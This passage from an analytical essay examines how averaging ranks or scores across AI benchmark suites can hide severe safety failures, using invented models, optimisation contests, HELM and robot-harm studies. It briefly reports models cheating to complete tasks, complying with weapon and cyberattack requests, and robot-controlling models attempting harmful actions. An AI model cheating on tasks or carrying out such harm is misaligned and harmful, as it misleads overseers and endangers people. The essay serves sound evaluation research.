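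Suppose the capability scores stay the same, but the models now refuse 98.0, 99.9, 99.8 and 99.7 per cent of harmful requests. Their order on the safety test is unchanged, so the average ranks and all the statistical test results are too. This time A also has the best average score, 82.70 against 81.99 for B. But A answers 2 per cent of harmful requests and B only 0.1 per cent, so A fails 20 times as often.

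The difference matters most if people can try again. If someone makes 50 attempts, each with an independent chance of success, the probability of getting at least one harmful answer is about 64 per cent from A and about 5 per cent from B. A's result may be tolerable if the requests are to write something offensive, but it could well be a severe failure if they are for help with a chemical weapon. A severe failure is a result that would be unacceptable whatever the model's other results.

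On current safety tests, one model often fails several times as often as another, but the gap barely changes an average score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini failed four times as often, but the success rates were 98.6 and 94.3 per cent. In a suite of ten benchmarks, that difference would move the average score by 0.43 points, and Gemini would more than cancel it by leading by half a point on each of the other nine. On a test of how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, the rates were 0.8 and 8.0 per cent. That tenfold difference would move the same average by 0.72 points.

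These examples have a common cause. *InstructEval* points out that the measures whose values vary most have the most influence on a plain average. When A refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests, the safety scores span 79 points and each capability test spans three, so the safety test determines the order. When A refuses 98 per cent, the safety scores span only 1.9 points, so the safety test has less influence than any capability test, even though its formal weight is one tenth in both cases.

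Averaging ratios of failure rates instead of percentages would reverse the order. A makes 19 errors for every 20 of B's on the capability tests and 20 times as many on the safety test. The geometric mean of these ratios is

(0.95⁹ × 20)^(1/10) = 1.29,

so by this measure A's errors are 29 per cent larger than B's. The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* averages errors in this way, except that Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that extreme values do not have too much influence. Beyond a hundredfold difference from the baseline, a worse failure no longer changes the result, much as it makes no difference to a model already in last place.

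Ratios of small failure rates are also fragile. If the safety test contains 1,000 requests, B's rate of 0.1 per cent comes from one harmful answer, and a second would halve the ratio between A and B. This is a point in favour of ranks. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which proposes a way to combine many kinds of test result, accepts that turning scores into an order loses information that no later calculation can recover. But it argues that scores are often badly calibrated even within a single measure, so orderings can still give better results in practice. Poor calibration is a good reason to doubt whether A fails 20 times as often as B or only ten, but a much weaker reason to ignore a gap between 20 and 99 per cent, which no plausible grading error would close.

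### When every model fails

Finally, suppose that A still refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests, but B, C and D refuse only 24, 23 and 22 per cent. All four models are now unsafe, yet the average ranks are again 1.3, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9. A also has the best average score, 74.9 against 74.4 for B. The same score put A last when its rivals refused almost everything, and it now puts A first only because the others have become worse.

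Removing the capability tests would not solve the problem, because B would rank first on the safety test alone despite answering 76 per cent of harmful requests.

Tests of AI models that control robots have shown shared failures of this kind. In September 2026 the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled a real two-armed robot. Each model had 20 trials on each of five tasks, which included stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and mixing bleach with ammonia. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of the 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

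A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), gives refusal rates of 20 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and zero for MolmoAct2, an open model built for robots. Fable would rank first on refusals despite attempting the harmful task in four out of five trials. Its 20 per cent is also an average across five tasks with 20 trials each. All 20 refusals were on one task, so Fable refused that task every time and never refused the other four.

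Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes an earlier study of language models in robots that had a similar outcome. The researchers set up everyday scenes, such as helping an older person at home, and prompted the models to take part in physical harm, abuse or crime. "Every model failed our tests", the team said, and it called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

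RoboHarm also shows that the choice of safety measure can reverse a ranking. MolmoAct2 never refused but completed only 6 per cent of the harmful trials, compared with 34 per cent for Fable. Astra attempted 97 per cent and succeeded in 62 per cent of those attempts. MolmoAct2 therefore ranks last on refusals and first on harm avoided. It apparently avoided harm because it was bad at the tasks, which someone ranking the models by completed harm alone might mistake for safety.

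Letting capability make up for weak refusals creates a further problem, because the harm a model can do depends on both together. In tests by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting. But it averaged only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. A model as willing to help as Kimi K3 and as skilled as the US models would be more dangerous, yet it would have a better average rank and average score than Kimi K3 if a suite counted ExploitBench as an ordinary capability test.

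### How much of the vote does safety get?

In the invented suite, safety is one of ten tests, so it counts for a tenth of the average rank. That weight comes from the number of tests someone happened to include, not from a decision about how much safety should count.

Benchmarks are commonly given equal weight. For example, *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of AI agents and the software that connects them to their tools, calculates win rates by averaging equally over opponents and benchmarks. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that tasks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment, so thinking of each benchmark as a voter does not make equal weighting neutral. They also point out that adding many similar tasks to a suite unfairly favours the models that are good at them.

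If safety has a share w of the total weight, A's average rank is 1 + 3w and B's is 2 − w, so B overtakes A only when w exceeds a quarter. Replacing one capability test with a second safety test would not be enough. If A came last and B came first on both safety tests, their average ranks would be 1.6 and 1.8. If three of the ten tests were safety tests and the same pattern held, the averages would be 1.9 and 1.7, and B would lead.

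Grouping the existing tests can have the same effect. The image benchmark in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* ranks models on each measure, averages the ranks within each task and then averages over tasks, so a task with many measures has no more influence than a task with one. Likewise, averaging the ranks on the nine capability tests first, then weighting the result equally with the safety rank, would give A an average of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and B an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. B would then rank first, although the same scores put A first without grouping.

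Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a more systematic method, in which the designer of a suite chooses a measure of how similar the tasks are and a formula makes similar tasks share weight. Adding a near-copy of an existing task then barely changes the weights of very different tasks. The nine capability tests in the example produce identical scores, so a similarity measure based on scores would treat them as copies of one test, and safety would get about half the weight.

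That would put B first, but this has little to do with safety, because the method corrects for repetition without accounting for importance. Several similar tests of dangerous requests would also have to share their weight, even if they measured the worst harm in the suite. The designer must also choose how to measure similarity, and that choice could raise or lower the weight given to safety.

Another approach is to choose the weights openly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five safety evaluations. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals because the harms are serious. If an index or a ranking counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first.

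The first version of the index also omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to cover these areas later, but for now a model's behaviour in them doesn't affect its score.

Changing the weights in a suite cannot reveal a failure that none of its tasks test for. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written tests but much less safe when controlling the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate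 does not predict what would happen in ordinary homes, but a suite of only written tests would have missed the problem.

### Which failures does each summary hide?

A summary hides a failure if the model that fails still comes first. For average ranks, what matters is how many benchmarks the model fails and how many rivals it has. For average scores, the size of the failure matters as well. If A leads B by d points on every capability test and trails by s points on every safety test, and safety has a share w of the weight, A has the higher average score whenever

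(1 − w)d > ws.

The table applies both rules to the four invented models, with one or three safety tests in a suite of ten. The models' order on safety is always B, C, D, A.

| Safety tests | Refusal rates of A and B (%) | First by average rank | First by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 99 | A | B |
| 1 | 98.0 and 99.9 | A | A |
| 1 | 20 and 24 | A | A |
| 3 | 20 and 99 | B | B |
| 3 | 98.0 and 99.9 | B | A |
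| 3 | 20 and 24 | B | B |

Average ranks hide even a very large failure if it is confined to a small part of the suite, and average scores show it more clearly. But average scores hide failures that are small in percentage points, including some that multiply the risk. For example, a model with a refusal rate of 98.0 per cent on a safety test fails to refuse 20 times as often as one with a rate of 99.9 per cent, though their scores differ by only 1.9 points. If the suite has three such tests, average ranks show the difference more clearly, because 1.9 points on a safety test moves a model more places than one point on a capability test.

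Neither average ranks nor average scores can reveal a failure that all the models share. With three safety tests and refusal rates of 20 per cent for A and 24 per cent for B, both methods put B first, although B answers about three in four harmful requests. If every model's refusal rate fell by the same number of percentage points, the ranks and the gaps between average scores would stay the same.

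## Has rank averaging hidden failures in optimisation contests?

Optimisation algorithms search for the inputs that minimise some quantity, such as the cost of running a set of power stations. Researchers compare them on suites of mathematical functions with known minimum values. An algorithm's error on a function is the difference between the smallest value it finds and the true minimum. These comparisons have long relied on average ranks, but researchers often publish the errors too, and these show that a good rank has hidden a bad result more than once.

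The best-known contests take place at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC), a yearly conference of the engineering association IEEE. The CEC2017 suite has 29 functions, each in versions with 10, 30, 50 and 100 inputs, or dimensions. In *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart*, Muzakka, Shali and colleagues (2025) ran six algorithms 51 times on every function, because the algorithms use random numbers and their results vary between runs. They added a seventh algorithm in a 2026 revision. The size of the errors varied widely between functions. In 30 dimensions, jSO, the runner-up in the 2017 contest, had an average error of about 1 on function 15, 107 on function 12 and 1,593 on function 10.

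### Why the contests combine ranks with errors

The organisers of the 2017 contest scored errors and ranks separately and gave each half of the points. They added up an algorithm's errors over all the functions, and also its ranks, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four dimensions. If E is the weighted error and R the weighted rank, the score is

50 × (smallest E of any algorithm)/E + 50 × (smallest R of any algorithm)/R.

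An algorithm gets 100 points only if it is best on both.

Muzakka and colleagues did not want to rely on ranks alone, because an algorithm that wins narrowly on most functions can outrank one with a much smaller average error. Ranks can also reward differences too small to matter. Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, imagine two algorithms that reliably approach a minimum of zero, with average results of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. They call it "quite questionable" to rank the second above the first.

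Adding up errors has the opposite weakness, because functions with large values dominate the total. On function 15, the algorithm j2020 had an average error of about 45, roughly forty times jSO's. If jSO had done as badly there, its total error would have risen by only 44, less than 3 per cent of its error on function 10.

The combined score does penalise a large enough total error. Suppose that, in a field of seven, one algorithm has the best ranks but a total error a thousand times the smallest. It gets 50 points for its ranks and 0.05 for its error. The algorithm with the smallest error gets 50 points for its error and at least 7 for its ranks, so it wins.

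### One function out of 29

To stop functions with large values from dominating, Muzakka and colleagues divide each average error by the function's minimum value, which gives a relative error ε. They then replace ε with

ε/(1 + ε)

and average the result over the functions. Small errors barely change, while a relative error of 1 becomes 0.5 and no error, however large, can exceed 1.

LSHADE-cnEpSin took third place in the 2017 contest. On the CEC2017 functions in 10 dimensions, it is fourth of the seven algorithms by average rank, at 3.998, but last by this error score. Its error is 0.069, while the others range from 0.031 to 0.039.

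Most of that gap comes from one function. The earlier version of the study, which gives LSHADE-cnEpSin the same error score, lists the average error on each function. A score of 0.069 means the bounded errors on the 29 functions add up to about 2.00. Each function's minimum is 100 times its number, so the bounded errors on the first 28 can be calculated from the list, and they add up to 1.05. The remaining 0.96 must come from the last function, number 30. The table repeats the subtraction for all six algorithms. Its last column is accurate to about 0.02, because the published scores have only three decimals.

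| Algorithm | Error score | Total over 29 functions | First 28 functions | Function 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSHADE-cnEpSin | 0.069 | 2.00 | 1.05 | **0.96** |
| LSHADE | 0.037 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| j2020 | 0.037 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| jSO | 0.036 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| NL-SHADE-RSP | 0.035 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| ARRDE | 0.031 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

A bounded error of 0.96 corresponds to an average error in the tens of thousands, compared with roughly 400 for LSHADE, jSO and ARRDE (the algorithm the study introduces). Without function 30, LSHADE-cnEpSin would still have the highest error of the six, but only slightly, at 0.037 compared with 0.034 for LSHADE.

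Average rank could hardly have shown this. With seven algorithms and 29 functions, falling from first place to last on one function worsens an algorithm's average rank by at most 6/29, or 0.21 places, because ranks ignore how far apart the errors are. The real effect may have been much smaller, because Muzakka and colleagues rank the algorithms in each run and then average the ranks. If only four of the 51 runs had gone wrong, falling from first to last in those four would have worsened the average rank by 0.016 places. Narrow wins on other functions could offset that, such as the one on function 7, where LSHADE-cnEpSin had the lowest average error of the six, 11.96 against 12.03 for jSO.

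The error score shows the failure, but the score is bounded, which limits how much the failure counts. If the average error on function 30 had been a million times larger, the score would have risen only from 0.069 to about 0.070. Without the bound, it would have been around 0.8, some twenty times that of the other algorithms. Muzakka and colleagues chose the bound so that no single badly solved problem can dominate the result. Demšar gave much the same reason for preferring ranks to scores.

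Dividing by the minimum value also introduces an arbitrary weighting. The suite's designers set each function's minimum by adding a constant that is unrelated to how much an error matters. An error of 300 counts as 0.5 on function 3, where the minimum is 300, and as 0.09 on function 30, where the minimum is 3,000.

The failure barely affects the overall CEC2017 results, because the 10-dimensional functions have a weight of only 0.1. An error score of 0.069 on those functions instead of 0.037 adds 0.003 to a weighted error of 0.173. LSHADE-cnEpSin is first by both rank and error in 100 dimensions and comes third overall.

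*RCMAES* (Muzakka, Möller and Finsterbusch, 2026) has a similar case, from a comparison of a partly different set of seven algorithms on the same suite. In 10 dimensions, LSRTDE was third by average rank but last by bounded error, at 0.063. A very bad result on one function would be enough to explain its excess error, but the overall scores don't show which function that would be. In 30 dimensions, LSRTDE was first on both measures. The 2026 contest uses only the 30-dimensional functions, so LSRTDE's weakness in 10 dimensions would not affect its result there.

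In the same comparison, poor results on one function decided a close contest. The new algorithm, RCMAES, finished between 0.04 and 0.14 places behind LSRTDE in 30, 50 and 100 dimensions, but would have had the better average rank without function 29.

### Better ranks with larger errors

LSHADE-cnEpSin and LSRTDE had good average ranks in 10 dimensions, but neither came first. On other suites, algorithms have come first by average rank despite clearly larger errors than a rival. The table gives three comparisons from Muzakka and colleagues' revised study, each of seven algorithms.

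| Suite | Algorithm with the better rank | Average rank | Error score | Rival | Average rank | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC2011, largest budget | LSHADE-cnEpSin (1st) | 2.734 | 0.102 | ARRDE | 2.812 | 0.072 |
| CEC2020, 10 dimensions | NL-SHADE-RSP (1st) | 2.988 | 0.018 | ARRDE | 3.420 | 0.009 |
| CEC2019 | jSO (3rd) | 3.629 | 0.110 | j2020 | 3.911 | 0.009 |

CEC2011 contains 22 simplified engineering problems, such as designing antennas, scheduling power stations and planning spacecraft paths. LSHADE-cnEpSin came first by average rank but fourth by error. Muzakka and colleagues suggest that it did better on slightly more problems, while ARRDE had lower errors overall. Nobody knows the true minimum of these problems, so they measured errors from the best solution any of the seven algorithms found. The errors would look small even if all seven had missed a much better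 solution.

The CEC2019 case has the largest gap: jSO had the better rank, but its error score was about twelve times the other algorithm's. Each of the suite's ten functions can add less than 0.1 to the score, so jSO must have had substantial errors on at least two of them.

Two of the three comparisons favour ARRDE, whose designers tuned it on CEC2017 and CEC2020 using a combination of average rank and bounded error. This weakens the evidence that ARRDE is the better algorithm, but not the evidence that ranks and errors can disagree. The gap between jSO and j2020 does not involve ARRDE.

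Some official contest scores leave out bad runs. The CEC2020 error score uses only an algorithm's best run on each function. The CEC2019 contest counted correct digits in the best 25 runs, and Muzakka and colleagues' version of that count leaves out the worst 26 of 51 runs. By that count NL-SHADE-LBC narrowly beats ARRDE, 83.36 to 83.00, although its error score over all the runs is worse, at 0.079 compared with ARRDE's 0.009.

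### Feasible first, but only within each problem

Muzakka and colleagues left some requirements out of the CEC2011 engineering problems because they were studying algorithms that only have to keep each input within a range. Real designs usually have to satisfy further constraints, such as physical limits or a fixed supply of some resource. A solution that breaks a constraint is infeasible and may be useless, no matter how well it scores on the objective.

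CEC has separate contests for constrained problems. Hellwig and Beyer describe their ranking rules, under which any feasible solution beats any infeasible one. Two feasible solutions are ranked by objective value, and two infeasible ones by how badly they break the constraints. The equivalent for AI models would be to compare usefulness only among models that meet a safety requirement.

Infeasible results are a real possibility in these contests. In only 12 of the 112 constrained problems in the 2017 suite (28 problems, each in four dimensions) do feasible solutions fill more than a thousandth of the search space. Each algorithm gets 25 runs on each problem, and the organisers rank the results in two ways:

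- By averages, the algorithm with the largest share of feasible runs comes first. Ties go to the smaller average violation of the constraints, then to the better average value.
- By medians, the organisers sort each algorithm's runs from best to worst and compare the middle ones, with feasible solutions ahead of infeasible ones.

An algorithm can fail in 12 of its 25 runs and still have a feasible median, so the second ranking may not reflect failures in almost half of its runs. The first ranking does reflect them, because even one infeasible run places an algorithm behind every rival that has none.

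But the organisers then add up both ranks over all the problems, so feasibility loses its priority. With 12 algorithms, one that drops from first to last on a problem loses 11 places in each ranking, or 22 points in total. It can win those points back by moving up one place in both rankings on 11 other problems, even if its objective values there are only slightly lower.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2018) applied these rules to 12 algorithms, including two of their own, in *Multiobjective Differential Evolution Enhanced with Principle Component Analysis for Constrained Optimization*. In 30 dimensions, their algorithm HECO-PDE won with 138 points, ahead of HECO-DE with 164 (fewer is better). If HECO-PDE had dropped from first to last in both rankings on one problem because it found no feasible solution, its total would have risen to 160. HECO-DE's total would have fallen by at most 2 points,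 to 162, so HECO-PDE would still have won.

In the 10-dimensional results, LSHADE-IEpsilon ranks last of the 12 algorithms on problem 28 when they are ranked by averages, but third over all 28 problems. CAL-SHADE ranks first on problem 28 and eleventh overall. The ranks do not show whether LSHADE-IEpsilon came last because of infeasible runs or only because of a poor value, which would matter a great deal to anyone with a problem like number 28.

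Nor do the ranks reveal a problem that nobody solved, because the algorithm with the smallest violation still gets rank 1.

The contests do require entrants to publish the missing information for every problem, including the share of feasible runs, the worst result and the average violation. Hellwig and Beyer object that this makes the tables very long and comparisons difficult. Nine measures at three stages of the search on 28 problems make 756 entries for one algorithm at one problem dimension, so a reader who wants a winner is likely to look at the summed ranks instead.

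### From test functions to AI models

Average ranks are calculated the same way for AI models, and the contest results show that the gap between rank and performance can be large for real competitors as well as invented ones.

These results are weak evidence of how often this would happen with AI models. Muzakka and colleagues compared closely related algorithms, several of them descendants of LSHADE, and the contests with published divergences are not a random sample. Language models also differ from one another in ways these algorithms do not, including how their developers trained them to refuse requests.

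The consequences of failure also differ. Even an error in the tens of thousands on function 30 harms nobody. In real engineering, someone can often run an optimiser 51 times, check the constraints and keep the best design, so scoring by the best run is fairly reasonable. But a chatbot's user usually gets one answer, and a person seeking help with a weapon can ask 51 times and keep the most harmful answer. Assessing that risk requires counting the worst runs, which the CEC2019 and CEC2020 scores leave out.

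The constrained contests also allow algorithms to pass through infeasible points on the way to a solution, because evaluating a bad design on a computer does no damage. An AI agent that deletes a company's records halfway through a task has caused harm, even if it finishes the task correctly. A feasibility rule for agents would therefore have to cover every action, not just the final result.

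## How easily can a ranking be changed by adding competitors or training on the tests?

A model's average rank depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own, so adding a model can change the order of two others. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. One model, here called X, scores 10 on each of three tasks, and another, Y, scores 12, 12 and 8. Y ranks first because it wins two of the three tasks. Then a newcomer scores 9 on every task. It loses to X on all three but beats Y on the third, which leaves X and Y with the same mean win rate. Adding a second newcomer with the same scores puts X ahead.

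| Model | Scores | Mean win rate, X and Y only | With one newcomer | With two newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Y | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On any one benchmark, the gap in places between two models is one more than the number of competitors that score between them. No model scores between 10 and 12, so Y's two wins are worth one place each, with or without the newcomers. Both newcomers score between 8 and 10, so X's win on the third task grows from one place to three. A win by more points therefore counts for more places only if more competitors score between the two models.

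Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect in HELM. Its top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. They expect this to happen often, because developers tend to release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, so the largest version beats the smaller ones on every task while other developers' models beat them only on some. Someone could raise a model's rank by submitting many near-copies of it, each slightly worse.

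In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on accuracy, speed and brevity, using history questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it widened the gap between their speed ranks. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

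Adding competitors can also change how much a safety failure counts. In the invented suite of nine capability tests and one safety test, A refused only 20 per cent of harmful requests but had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of B with 1.9. Suppose we add seven models that do worse than the original four on every capability test but refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests. A drops from fourth to eleventh on the safety test and its average rank becomes 2.0, so B, still at 1.9, takes first place.

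Suppose instead that the newcomers are two near-copies of A, slightly weaker and less safe than A but still ahead of B on capability. B's average rank worsens to 3.7, while A's stays at 1.3. A's lead over B was not significant among four models, but it is now 2.4 places, just above the critical difference of 2.38, even though neither model's scores have changed.

### Arrow's theorem

With average ranks, Borda counts and mean win rates, the order of two models can depend on how other models score, not only on how those two compare on each benchmark. All three methods therefore violate a requirement that seems reasonable, which researchers who study voting call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

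In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule based on rankings has to violate this or some other reasonable requirement. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three benchmarks and three models, no method of combining the rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The method gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the individual benchmarks.
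- If every benchmark puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single benchmark decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the others.
- The order of X and Y does not depend on any other model.

Pairwise majority is the obvious way to meet the last condition. It puts X above Y if X beats Y on more benchmarks than Y beats X, but it may not produce a ranking. In HELM's formal logic results, where all three models had the same average rank, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. These results form a cycle, so none of the three models is first. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures for such cycles and found them in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

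The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. Average scores meet the last condition because a model's average does not depend on its competitors. But averaging assumes that scores are comparable across benchmarks, and Demšar recommended ranks to avoid that assumption.

### Significance depends on the competitors too

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that adding irrelevant competitors can make the difference between two algorithms statistically significant. In their example, algorithm A is 30 points less accurate than B on ten data sets and 30 points more accurate on ten others. The t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test all give a p-value of 1, the strongest possible result in favour of no difference. The example then adds algorithms C, D and E to the comparison.

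| Algorithm | Accuracy, first ten data sets (%) | Accuracy, other ten (%) | Rank, first ten | Rank, other ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 5 | 3 | **4.0** |
| B | 80 | 50 | 1 | 4 | **2.5** |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Benavoli and colleagues give the best algorithm the highest number, so in their paper the average ranks of A and B are 2 and 3.5. On the first ten data sets, C, D and E all score between A and B, so B ranks four places above A. On the other ten, no algorithm scores between them, so A ranks only one place above B. The resulting gap of 1.5 in average rank exceeds the 1.4 that the post-hoc test requires, so B counts as significantly better than A.

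A researcher could produce this result unintentionally by testing a new algorithm together with several weaker variants of it. On benchmarks where the new algorithm beats an existing one, the variants often rank between the two and widen the gap in rank. Where it loses, the variants rank below both and leave the gap unchanged.

Adding competitors can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, algorithm B was better than algorithm A by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the sign test detected this 94 per cent of the time. After three much better algorithms were added, the test based on average ranks detected it only 4.6 per cent of the time. The added algorithms almost never scored between A and B, so the gap in average rank between A and B hardly changed, while the critical difference needed for significance grew with the number of algorithms.

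The effect also occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes on 54 data sets, alongside two other classifiers from a pool of five. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers.

They recommend replacing the post-hoc test on average ranks with a sign test or Wilcoxon test on each pair of classifiers, corrected for the number of comparisons. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the two versions of naive Bayes, no matter which other classifiers are in the comparison.

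This solves only part of the problem. The correction becomes stricter as models are added, so a new competitor can still make a difference non-significant, although it can no longer make one significant. Pairwise results can also form a cycle, leaving no overall ranking. And a p-value of 1 doesn't show that A and B differ by 30 points on every data set. If the first ten data sets were safety tests, anyone choosing between A and B would need to know that A scored 50 on them and B scored 80.

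### When more competitors help

Adding competitors can even reverse a significant result. *Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) constructs a case with 500 problems on which lower scores are better. On 100 of them, A scores 1 and B scores 99. On the other 400, A scores 99 and B scores 98. With one other algorithm, which always comes last, A has an average rank of 1.8 and B has 1.2. Jing and Liu then add 97 algorithms with evenly spaced scores, and the average ranks become 79.4 for A and 98.2 for B. The added algorithms change a significant advantage for B into a significant advantage for A, both at the 0.1 per cent level.

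The same reversal occurs with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each algorithm from its wins and losses. It gives A a 20 per cent chance of beating B in the small field and a 99.92 per cent chance in the large one. In both fields, A beats B on 100 of 500 problems.

The result from the large field may be the right one. A is 98 points better than B on 100 problems and one point worse on 400, so many people would choose A. With a competitor at every score in between, an algorithm's rank on each problem equals its score, and A's average rank of 79.4 is also its average score. Jing and Liu extend this idea to an "absolute" rank, which estimates an algorithm's place among all possible algorithms. Whether extra competitors improve a ranking therefore depends on how their scores are spread. Evenly spread competitors make ranks behave like scores, while a cluster of near-copies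 exaggerates any gap it falls in.

### HELM's change of rule

HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests used measures with different scales. In 2025 its organisers chose the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues report that the organisers made this change because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small variations in scores.

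Both problems appear in later results from Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre that created HELM. Its leaderboard for long documents ranks eleven models by their mean score on five tasks. The table shows the top five, with average ranks calculated from the same published scores.

| Model | Mean score | Average rank among these five | Average rank among all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
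| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

GPT-4.1 is first by both mean score and average rank. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score but fifth by average rank, and Llama 4 Maverick is the reverse. Among the five models, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash tie on average rank. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite puts Maverick ahead, because Flash Lite scored below Maverick but above Flash on one task, summarising novels. Flash Lite beat Flash there by 0.155 to 0.151, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 100 test items per task.

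Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also uses mean scores. One of its seven benchmarks is a safety test, so a model that scores seven points lower on safety loses one point overall. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, so its organisers will probably keep using mean scores.

### Varied suites are less stable

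Mean scores do not depend on competitors, but a ranking based on them can change when the gaps between models on one task narrow, even if their order on that task stays the same. Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They measured each benchmark's diversity as one minus Kendall's W, so diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the tasks show no agreement. They also measured how far irrelevant changes could move models in the overall ranking. They added other models to the benchmarks that combine ranks, and in those that average scores they narrowed the gaps on a task by putting random errors into its answer key.

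In both groups, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a mixture of two extremes, a suite that repeats one task and a suite with random rankings. This makes sense because if every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the competitors or the scale can't alter the overall ranking. When tasks disagree, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each disagreement gets.

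A suite that covers both capability and safety is deliberately diverse, since a safety test that ranked the models in the same order as the capability tests would not affect the ranking. Such suites are therefore likely to be unstable. In the invented suite, for example, average scores put A last because its refusal rate was 79 points below B's. Suppose that the designers add easy requests, which all four models refuse, until these make up 90 per cent of the safety test. A's refusal rate rises to 92 per cent and B's to 99.9 per cent. A now has the best average score, 82.10 against 81.99 for B, although no model behaves differently. The average ranks stay the same, with A in first place.

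### When majorities are consistent

Arrow's theorem requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real results are less varied. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking from pairwise majority. The rankings they combine come from different measures on one data set, such as accuracy and speed, instead of different benchmarks.

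- **Single-peaked rankings.** Someone can line up the models, for example by size, so that each measure has one best point on the line and models rank lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models contains a group that each measure ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-consensus.** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

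The guarantee for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also requires an odd number of measures.

On MMLU's questions about ageing, for instance, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The three rankings are single-peaked if the models are ordered with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle. That model beats each of the others on two of the three measures, so pairwise majority ranks it first.

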